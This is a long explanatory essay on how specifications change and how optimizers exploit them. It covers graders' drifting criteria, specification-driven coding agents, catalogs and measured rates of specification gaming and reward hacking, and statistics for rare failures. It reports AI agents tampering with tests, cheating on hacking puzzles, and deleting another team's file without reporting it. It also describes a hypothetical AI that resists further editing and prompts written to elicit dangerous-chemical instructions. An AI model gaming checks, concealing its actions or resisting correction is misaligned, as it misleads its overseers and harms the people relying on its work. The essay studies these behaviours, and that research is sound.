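According to several older arguments, even careful writers cannot avoid discoveries that change the specification. *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), by William Swartout and Robert Balzer, describes a machine that sorts packages by sliding them down branching chutes with a switch at each fork. The natural specification is that every package reaches its own bin. But packages slide at different speeds, and sometimes two arrive so close together that the switch has no time to move between them. The specification then needs a rule for misrouted packages, and this need arises only once somebody has chosen chutes and switches.

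Barry Boehm wrote in *Requirements That Handle IKIWISI, COTS, and Rapid Change* (2000) that when developers ask users to specify a screen in advance, the users tend to answer "I'll know it when I see it". He shortened this to IKIWISI.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems of social policy "wicked", partly because nobody can state them fully before considering solutions. Someone who sees poverty as a lack of income will gather different facts from someone who sees it as a lack of schooling, and each description already points to a remedy. Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, meaning no test that shows the problem is solved, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Much software is less wicked, since a team can usually withdraw a bad feature more easily than a city can remove a motorway.

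Some of these arguments are more of a problem for convergence than others. The owner of the sorting machine wants packages in the right bins throughout, and only the details grow. Boehm's users don't prevent convergence either, if they really know the right screen when they see it. The person in the model of Amin and colleagues cannot write down the weights, but the proof works as long as they can recognize a bad result and judge the same behavior the same way every time. If people's verdicts depend on which solutions they have already seen, as Rittel and Webber's argument suggests, the target changes as the loop runs.

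### Graders whose criteria drift

Studies of people who grade language model output offer evidence on how consistent their verdicts are. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that turns grading criteria into automatic checks. In the task they were given, a language model extracted entity names from 100 tweets. Participants marked some outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best agreed with their marks.

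The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

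The added criteria look like discoveries. The relaxed criterion is more troubling, because the graders changed their standard to suit what the model was already doing. A revision loop can also end this way, with people changing their intent to match the behavior. The two graders may have realized that their first rule was unreasonable or simply got used to the faults, and the study cannot show which. Consistent grades would not settle the matter either, because one participant twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades.

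The sessions lasted no more than 75 minutes, and most participants kept the supplied task. People probably have firmer criteria for their own work. But experts judging ideas in their own fields were not very consistent either. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers each rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, too little to distinguish from no change, so the ratings were noisy but did not clearly drift in one direction. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system for selecting AI-generated ideas to the first set of ratings. The system's apparent gains disappeared after they corrected for changes in each person's rating of the repeated idea. That correction relies on a single,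 noisily rated idea per person, so it is weak evidence that the gains were unreal.

A much larger dataset does show a common drift toward stricter standards. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It rose by a similar amount among votes from the same network address, so newcomers cannot explain the whole change. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of visitors' questions made little difference.

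Visitors' comparisons were steadier, and in 2024 they chose the stronger model over the weaker one about as often at the end as at the start. A project may therefore get more stable answers by asking reviewers which of two versions is better than by asking whether a version is good enough. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether visitors had come to want more, which would be a changed need, or had become better at spotting flaws, which would be better observation of the same behavior.

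Later tools apply part of the lesson from EvalGen. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds grading criteria during a model's training, as comparisons between its answers expose new errors. The new criteria included rewards for evidence and penalties for needless detail. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that many evaluation tools still require users to supply criteria in advance, and presents a tool that derives them from examples. Adding criteria is a good response to discoveries, but it does not help when the meaning of existing criteria has changed.

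### Specifications written for coding agents

In spec-driven development, a developer writes or approves a specification in ordinary language, and an AI agent writes code from it. Misstatements in the specification can do more harm here than with human programmers, who may ask about a gap. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) notes that agents often fill gaps with assumptions and return code that appears to answer the request.

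*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 practitioners. Some found that reading an agent's draft specification showed them what they had not yet decided, and their intent kept developing as they built. In 266 active public repositories, however, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit (a saved set of changes), so there was no record of anyone revising them.

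Much of this apparent stability comes from how the tools store specifications. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, creates a new file for each change and moves it to an archive when the work is done. A revision therefore often appears as a new file, and the move erases the old file's recorded history. Other files stay unchanged because people have stopped maintaining them. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that still sets a 30-minute session limit after the team has deliberately changed the code to 60. They call this spec decay and note that counting commits cannot detect it.

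Counting revisions also reveals little when much of the code does not come from a specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) examines a university course in which eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application with coding agents. The assignment required them to write each specification before the code it described, but about one in seven of their 277 specifications entered the repository together with that code. One team rewrote its repository's history to backdate its specifications. Agents wrote 69% of the specifications, sometimes from a prompt of a few words. Only 36% of the surveyed students believed they could assess whether generated code was correct. The researchers could trace only 39% of the added lines of code to any specification, so much of the code could change without anyone revising a specification.

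Developers revise their standing instructions to agents, which are files of project rules that an agent can consult on each new task, more often than their specifications. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 67.0% of these files for Claude Code had more than one commit, compared with 59.8% for GitHub Copilot and 59.4% for OpenAI Codex. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which cites a sample of 2,303 files, says they grow through frequent small additions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that most changes adjusted existing instructions, with no clear pattern in their timing. One likely reason for the difference is that a bad standing instruction causes trouble repeatedly, whereas developers may never reread the specification of a finished feature.

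### What a fall in churn can mean

Teams often take falling churn as a sign that a specification is nearly right. A simple model shows why this can mislead. If each report concerns a different fault, the number of revisions in a month is

revisions = uses × faulty × noticed × reported × accepted.

Here "uses" is the number of times that people use or test the system, and "faulty" is the share of uses in which it behaves contrary to intent. The remaining factors are the share of those faults that somebody notices, the share of noticed faults that people report, and the share of reports that lead to a change in the text. Only the faulty share measures how close the behavior is to intent. In this invented example, monthly revisions fall from 10 to 2 for four different reasons:

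| What happened | Uses | Faulty | Noticed | Reported | Accepted | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| The system improved | 10,000 | **0.2%** | 50% | 40% | 50% | 2 |
| The team cut testing | **2,000** | 1% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 2 |
| Users gave up reporting | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | **8%** | 50% | 2 |
| A contract froze the text | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 40% | **10%** | 2 |

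The spacecraft study includes an extreme case of falling use. Two of its seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, were lost at Mars, which ended both the use of their flight software and the need to revise it.

To tell these explanations apart, a team has to measure the factors separately. It can start by recording how much people use and test the system, and in how many different situations. If total churn falls while churn per thousand uses stays level, churn is falling because the team is observing the system less.

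Estimating the share of uses that are faulty requires an audit, in which somebody closely examines a random sample of uses whether or not anyone complained. In the example, an audit of 1,000 uses would find about ten faults if users had given up reporting, but only two if the system had improved. Comparing the audited faults with users' reports also shows how many faults go unnoticed or unreported. These estimates cover only faults that the auditors can see.

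Requests the team refused or postponed are evidence of a frozen contract, so the project should keep them along with the ones it accepted. It should also record workarounds, because the flight teams handled seven missing requirements by changing procedures and left the software's requirements unchanged.

To check whether reviewers' standards have changed, a team can have them judge the same saved outputs every few months, mixed in with new ones so that the reviewers do not recognize them. If their verdicts on the old outputs change, their standards have changed. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this method on 18 unchanged models. The share of "both are bad" votes for these models rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, but by only 0.19 after the researchers subtracted the shift they had measured on other unchanged models.

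A team can label each revision as a misstatement, a discovery or a changed need, because the three won't necessarily decline together. Misstatements should become rare as people correct the text. Discoveries should slow while the same people use the system in the same ways, then pick up when new users arrive. Changed needs may continue for as long as anyone uses the system. If laws and customers keep changing but the specification doesn't, the most likely explanation is that nobody is maintaining it.

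## How optimizers find gaps, and what catalogs of specification gaming record

A specification can score almost every behavior correctly and still produce a bad one, because an optimizer returns whichever behavior scores highest, and that may be one whose score is far too high. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. This reward was sensible for most ways of raising that face, such as lifting the block, but the arm flipped the block over instead, which raised the face without stacking the block.

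### Why search favors overrated behavior

When a specification overrates a bad behavior, that behavior rises toward the top of the ranking, where the optimizer is more likely to select it. Underrating a good behavior can do much less harm because the optimizer may still return another good one.

Suppose one policy in 1,000 exploits a gap in the specification, and any such policy outscores every policy that doesn't. A search that tries n policies at random finds an exploit with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% for 10 policies, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The specification has the same flaw in all three cases, but a team that runs only the 10-policy search will usually miss it.

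Milder errors do less damage. Suppose instead that each policy's score is its true value plus a random error, and that both follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best score among 10 policies averages 2.2, half of it true value and half error. Among 1,000 policies, it averages 4.6, with the same split. The gap between score and true value widens as the search grows, but the chosen policy still improves. Searching harder stops helping when a few errors are far larger than any real difference in quality. In the video game Qbert, for example, one agent found a bug that quickly gave it close to a million points.

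*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list behind the article by Krakovna and colleagues, includes the Qbert bug. It also describes programs that learn a model of their environment and then search it for a good plan. Their plans tend to run through the parts of the environment that the model represents worst. Developers often train language models against a learned reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and this training can exploit the reward model's errors in the same way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that combining several reward models substantially reduces the problem, presumably because a behavior that one of them overrates by accident seldom gets an inflated score from all the others.

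Reinforcement learning also makes language models game specifications more. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating its work, and it games the specification by omitting the link more often for angry customers. They compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before and one from after reinforcement learning on reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed specifications more often, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

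However, more capable models don't always cheat more. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The institute thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal. A more capable model has more exploits to choose from, but other parts of its training affect whether it uses them.

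### What replaces a banned behavior

When designers ban the highest-scoring behavior, the optimizer returns the highest-scoring one that remains. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy" because the replacement is often a close variant of the banned behavior. Behaviors with similar effects tend to earn similar scores, so a close variant probably scores well too. But the replacement can also be quite different, as when the agent in the age program example went from storing results to deleting tests.

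*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the pattern with an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the prohibited list, it starts to research a new one. When they ban it from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then considers paying people to do it, then an advertising campaign for voluntary use. One more patch seems to work, until the AI becomes capable enough to resist further editing and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

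The bans in the story fail because each one prohibits a method, while the goal rewards an effect that many methods can produce. They also fail because the AI gains new options between patches, so a ban that covers everything it can do today may not cover what it can do next year.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching. They turned 32 real regulations with known loopholes into simulated environments and left out the amendments that had closed those loopholes. They then trained a language model to propose plans that scored well under the original rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. After each round, the system turned every successful exploit into a written patch and added it to the model's prompt. Plans that violated a patch received no reward. The trained model found loopholes matching 61% of the real amendments,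 compared with 43% for the same model given the growing list of patches but no training.

In the airline environment, the model earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. One of its plans used "hidden city" tickets, where a traveler books a flight to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. The plan recommended bringing only carry-on luggage, since airlines send checked bags to the final destination. It also advised against linking frequent flyer accounts to these bookings, because that would make the pattern easier to detect. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the real record.

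In five environments, Liu and colleagues continued patching for 100 rounds. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes found was still growing at the end. Many patches ruled out an exploit's visible form but not its mechanism, so later plans with lower scores often kept the old exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patches. Patching may therefore have reduced the gains from gaming without ending it. The experiment probably overstates how long this would continue elsewhere, because every regulation came with known loopholes and the training gave extra reward to plans that beat the best score so far. A lawmaker who understood the mechanism might also write better patches than an automated system does.

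### When a patch is enough

Arbital's argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for whatever achieves a goal, so that blocking one route sends it to another. The domain must be so rich that nobody can list all the close variants of a banned behavior. And the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. A designer who bans the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none is a near-equivalent. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but winning is defined exactly, so nobody has to keep patching that definition. Liu and colleagues also tested 40 further environments with deliberately planted loopholes, where discoveries leveled off much sooner because the model had found all the loopholes. A test with a handful of planted exploits can therefore make patching look more effective than it would be on real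 rules.

Patches also work better against a weak search, and their protection lasts only until someone runs a larger one. In the example where one policy in 1,000 is an exploit, a search of 10 policies might happen to find one. If the designers ban it, the chance that the other nine include another is below 1%. A search of 10,000 finds about ten exploits, so banning the best one leaves about nine. If exploits resemble one another, banning one might also block some of the rest, but a search that starts near the banned policy is also more likely to find any that the ban missed.

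A system may learn what a patch is for. Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers ban breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one, and they keep adding bans for new colors. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the bans as examples and infer the general rule. A commenter on the post is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white ones. Another replies that the wrong rule is sometimes simpler. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" fits the evidence at least as well as any account of what those people value.

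Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected to Arbital's argument on different grounds. In a comment on the entry, he wrote that people are unlikely to build systems that maximize a goal while ruling out certain solutions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". In practice, developers do patch rewards and training environments as exploits appear, as the Qwen Team did with its list of shortcuts, but they combine these patches with other training. Christiano's judgment still seems right for a system that relies on patches alone.

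### Effects of a ban on other exploits

If models generalize the purpose of a ban, banning one exploit should reduce others too. Most experiments test only whether a ban reduces the exploit it names. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit being tested, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed to begin with. Gaming fell almost to zero in a setting where agents could log invalid sales to reach a quota, but changed much less in the coding settings. The researchers expect such instructions to be less effective in real use, where nobody knows all the exploits in advance.

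In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models hacking puzzles that required breaking into a system to find hidden text. With a neutral prompt, the agents cheated or tried to in 33.0% of attempts. With a severe prompt, which listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure, the rate was 8.5%, though four models cheated more under the severe prompt. Some of the improvement may come from clearer rules, since the audit counted looking up a solution as cheating even though the neutral prompt didn't restrict web searches.

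Under the severe prompt, web searches made up less of the remaining cheating, and probing the test's own files and infrastructure made up more. The prompt had banned both, so this isn't quite a move to the nearest unblocked strategy, though it looks like one. The mix could also have changed because the ban reduced web searches more than probing, without any agent switching strategies.

A description of an exploit can also spread it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected. On new problems, 70% of the agents shown an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those shown an empty record. Vaid's agents saw worked examples, which are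 easier to copy than a line in a list of prohibitions, so a written ban may spread cheating much less.

Training can likewise spread gaming from one kind of task to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detectors transferred less widely. One trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognizing answers padded to look better, and vice versa, but transfer to or from gamed code was often little better than chance. A defense against one exploit is therefore likely to help mainly with similar exploits.

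Two training methods avoid penalizing the known exploit. Ward and colleagues had found that penalties pushed a model toward undetectable cheating. They instead channeled what the model learned about cheating into an adapter, a small set of weights that they could remove after training. During training the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts in one environment, but it did not learn to avoid the monitor, presumably because it was not penalized when caught. Removing the adapter cut all types of cheating to nearly zero.

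The second method ties the exploit to an instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by tampering with the test. During training, the prompt contained an instruction about the loophole, and the models exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed the instruction, the cheating almost disappeared. Designers must know the loophole to use this method, and models that avoid it may still exploit others. The adapter seems more likely to cover exploits that nobody has named, although it still needs a monitor that catches some of the cheating.

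### What the catalogs record

Victoria Krakovna started her list of specification gaming examples in 2018 by merging several earlier collections. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and she checks that it fits the definition. The copy in *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. At least a dozen involve exploiting bugs in simulated physics or in games. Only one involves a language model that writes text. It learned to produce obscenities because its reward accidentally had the wrong sign. In another entry, taken from a social media post, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

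The list has columns for a description, a video, the authors and the source. It has none for the repair or its result, and most descriptions leave both out. The entry on a simulated bicycle that circled its goal, for instance, omits the repair that researchers later published. Four entries say more:

- A researcher wanted to limit how fast digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and "play dead" in it. He randomized the test's inputs so that they could no longer recognize it, and they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time would pass about half of its tests and still gain speed outside them.
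- Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, designed fleets for a wargame tournament. It exploited the rules by, for example, spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenseless ships, and it won two years in a row. A commenter on Armstrong's post describes a change in the rules as a patch, and reports that Eurisko found a nearby unblocked strategy several times.
- Researchers purposely disabled the gripper of a robot arm. The arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open.
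- In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it forever. This happened when the researchers did not penalize leaving the play area, so the penalty apparently worked. The entry also describes exploits that such a penalty would not address, such as running up a ramp at the right angle to launch into the air.

In three of the four cases, the system found a way around the restriction. This fraction can't be used to estimate how often repairs fail, because successful repairs are less interesting to report. The one apparent success is mentioned only in a passing remark about another problem.

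As evidence about gaming in general, the list has the same weakness. It includes only behavior that somebody noticed, recognized as gaming, found amusing or alarming enough to publish, and thought worth submitting. That makes it more likely to include a creature that wins a jumping contest by growing a long pole and tipping over than a program that computes ages wrongly for old birth dates, an error nobody would notice until they tried one. The list also lacks a count of all the systems in which gaming could have occurred, so its 62 cases might come from a hundred projects or a million. The cases do prove that such gaps exist, and designers can use them as a checklist.

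A much larger catalog would not solve this problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. A language model sorted them into categories, and 217 count as reward hacking. But the reports are unverified, and their number depends on how many people use agents and how many of those users post complaints.

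### Measured rates in current models

Controlled tests can measure how often agents cheat, because the testers know how many runs they made. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that covers cheating by 20 models on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

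An average cheating rate can hide differences between scenarios. A model that averages 8% across 25 scenarios might cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. The second model would be easier to patch but more dangerous to anyone whose work resembles those two scenarios.

The rate also depends on what the testers count:

| Study | What counts as a case | Out of | Rate |
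|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | Runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis | Attempts with cheating, whether or not it worked | All attempts with the neutral prompt | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis | Passes with cheating | All passes with the neutral prompt | 37.1% |
| Vaid | Agents that cheated | Agents with no teammates' work to copy, told that passing the visible tests is enough | 33% |

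Kouremetis notes that earlier audits of the same set of hacking puzzles found cheating far less often, in 0.3% of logs in one audit and 3.4% of successful attempts in another. These figures don't necessarily conflict with his, because his agents had web search tools and he audited every attempt individually. Such differences make it risky to compare rates from different studies or infer a trend from them.

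Most of these figures probably undercount the behavior they cover, since they include only cheating that somebody detected. AISI treats its own results as lower bounds, because the language model that reviews its logs can miss cases. Asking the agents did not help much, since they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half of the time. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, also used a language model to search its logs, and found both agents gaming the grader and solutions leaking into the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such a reviewer by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. Its count is reliable for the planted exploits, but agents may also find others.

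None of these rates measures how often a model games its specification in everyday use, because testers often choose tasks that can be gamed. Some of the coding tasks that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used contain an incorrect test, so an agent can pass only by gaming. To estimate the everyday rate, a company would have to multiply the share of its tasks that contain an exploitable gap by the share of those gaps that the agent exploits. If 2% of tasks had a gap and the agent exploited 8% of them, it would game 0.16% of all tasks. Tests like Gray Swan's help estimate the share of gaps that an agent exploits. The share of tasks with a gap is harder to estimate, because it includes gaps that nobody has discovered yet.

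## How much unobserved behavior remains after testing

Testers can use a random sample of a system's behavior to estimate an upper limit on how often unseen faults occur. The simplest method assumes that each test is a random draw from the situations that arise in use, that the tests are independent, and that the tester recognizes every failure. Hidden attributes can keep the tester from recognizing some failures.

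### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its uses. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Passing all n tests makes large values of p implausible but doesn't prove that p is zero. Testers conventionally reject any p that would have given the system less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

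By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. A team would need three million tests without a failure to bring that limit down to one in a million.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who read of an operation with no reported complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. The rule gives an upper limit on the complication rate, which can be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators have drug companies use 3/n even for side effects that first surface after a drug is on the market, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

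Clean runs are also a poor way to tell whether a revision helped. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a language model before and after it was trained to write code that compares secret tokens safely. In 2,000 attempts, each version typically made no unsafe comparison, so the tests put the same upper limit on both failure rates. Confirming that the training had made the failure rarer took a few hundred thousand attempts.

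*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar limit in hours for software that runs continuously. An observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to it running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

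Civil aircraft often have to meet a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But to be 50% confident that software will run for another billion hours without failure, a tester must already have watched it run that long without one, which would take about 114,000 years. After a shorter test, the tester can be that confident only by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that a good record with similar products rarely justifies a belief that strong. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

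### Kinds of failure that no test has shown

The rule of three covers clean runs only. Most test runs find some faults, and the team then wants to know how many other kinds it has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they trap insects and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. *STADS* (2018) applies their statistics to software testing, including an estimator that Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new kind of failure is

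(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

To see why the formula works, suppose one kind of failure occurs at rate p. The chance that n tests miss it and the next test shows it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n tests is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first chance. Summing over all kinds of failure gives the formula, which doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

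The same calculation works for kinds of situations. If 50 of 1,000 tests each showed a kind of situation that no other test showed, the next use has about a 5% chance of bringing a new kind, so coverage is about 95%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that when testing has exposed no errors, the chance of an error is at most the chance of seeing a new kind of behavior, because the first error would itself be a new kind.

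A low estimate can coexist with a great many undiscovered faults. Suppose a system has 110 failure modes, meaning distinct ways to fail. Ten of them each occur once in 100 uses, and the other 100 each occur once in 100,000 uses. No use triggers more than one. A team runs some tests and then fixes every mode that surfaced, without breaking anything else. On average, this is what remains:

| Tests | Modes left | Failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses |
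|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 10.1% | 1,010,000 |
| 100 | 104 | 3.8% | 376,000 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 0.1% | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 0.09% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 0.04% | 3,700 |

A thousand tests will almost certainly reveal all ten common failure modes, and will reveal about one of the rare ones. Fixing these removes 99% of the failures but only 10% of the modes. The next 9,000 tests add very little, because each remaining mode is so rare that most still don't appear.

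After 1,000 tests, the Good–Turing estimate averages the correct value, 0.1%, but in any single run it depends on whether one or two rare modes appeared. There is a 37% chance that no mode appears exactly once, which makes the estimate zero. A team that gets zero should instead use an upper limit like the rule of three.

Whether the 99 remaining modes matter depends on how bad they are. Suppose each common failure costs $1 and each rare one $10,000. Before testing, the system causes an average of $10.10 of harm per use, with only $0.10 from common failures. After 1,000 tests and eleven successful fixes, it causes $9.90. The failure rate has fallen by 99%, but the expected harm has fallen by only 2%. Before testing, the two groups cause equal expected harm if a rare failure is 100 times as bad as a common one. Above that ratio, most of the harm comes from rare failures, which testing has barely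 reduced.

Developers usually find and fix frequent, severe failures early, so the severe failures left in a mature system tend to be rare, though not all rare failures are severe.

### How rare most software faults are

The 110 modes are invented, but real software has a similar pattern. In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published an analysis of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce his figures in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. On average, a single user would encounter each of the rarest 33.4% of a product's faults about once in 5,000 years, and each of another 28.2% about once in 1,580 years. These two groups received 61.6% of the fixes but caused only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. By contrast, faults that received 1.4% of the fixes caused 53.7% of the failures. The proportions were nearly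 the same in all nine products.

A fault that a single user would encounter once every 5,000 years appears about twice a year among 10,000 users, which is presumably how IBM learned of so many. A team testing a single copy before release would have almost no chance of finding such a fault.

Cobb and Mills concluded that testers should sample situations in proportion to how often they arise in use. By their calculation, a fix found this way improves the average time between failures 21 times as much as one found with tests designed to exercise every path through the code. They assume that path-covering tests are equally likely to find any fault, which is a rough approximation. Their measure also counts every failure equally. In the example with $10,000 failures, sampling in proportion to use cut expected harm by only 2%, so a team that fears rare disasters also has to search for them deliberately.

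Littlewood and Strigini show the diminishing returns of testing with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimate had risen less than fourfold while total running time had risen nearly twelvefold. They attribute this to frequent faults surfacing first, so that each later fix removes a rarer fault.

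### Forecasting failures worse than any in the test

The difference in scale between testing and use is especially large for language models. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that developers never observe to become prominent after release. But testers can also learn more from language models than from most software. The models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so a prompt that produced a good answer may have had a measurable chance of producing a bad one.

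Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the probability p that the model responds with a particular bad behavior, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Rank the prompts by p. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest value represents roughly the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the worst in 100.
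3. Convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Fit a line to the top ten.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

For instance, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A team that never saw a bad answer in testing could still predict that some users will find a prompt that regularly produces one.

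Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that another model wrote to extract instructions for 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

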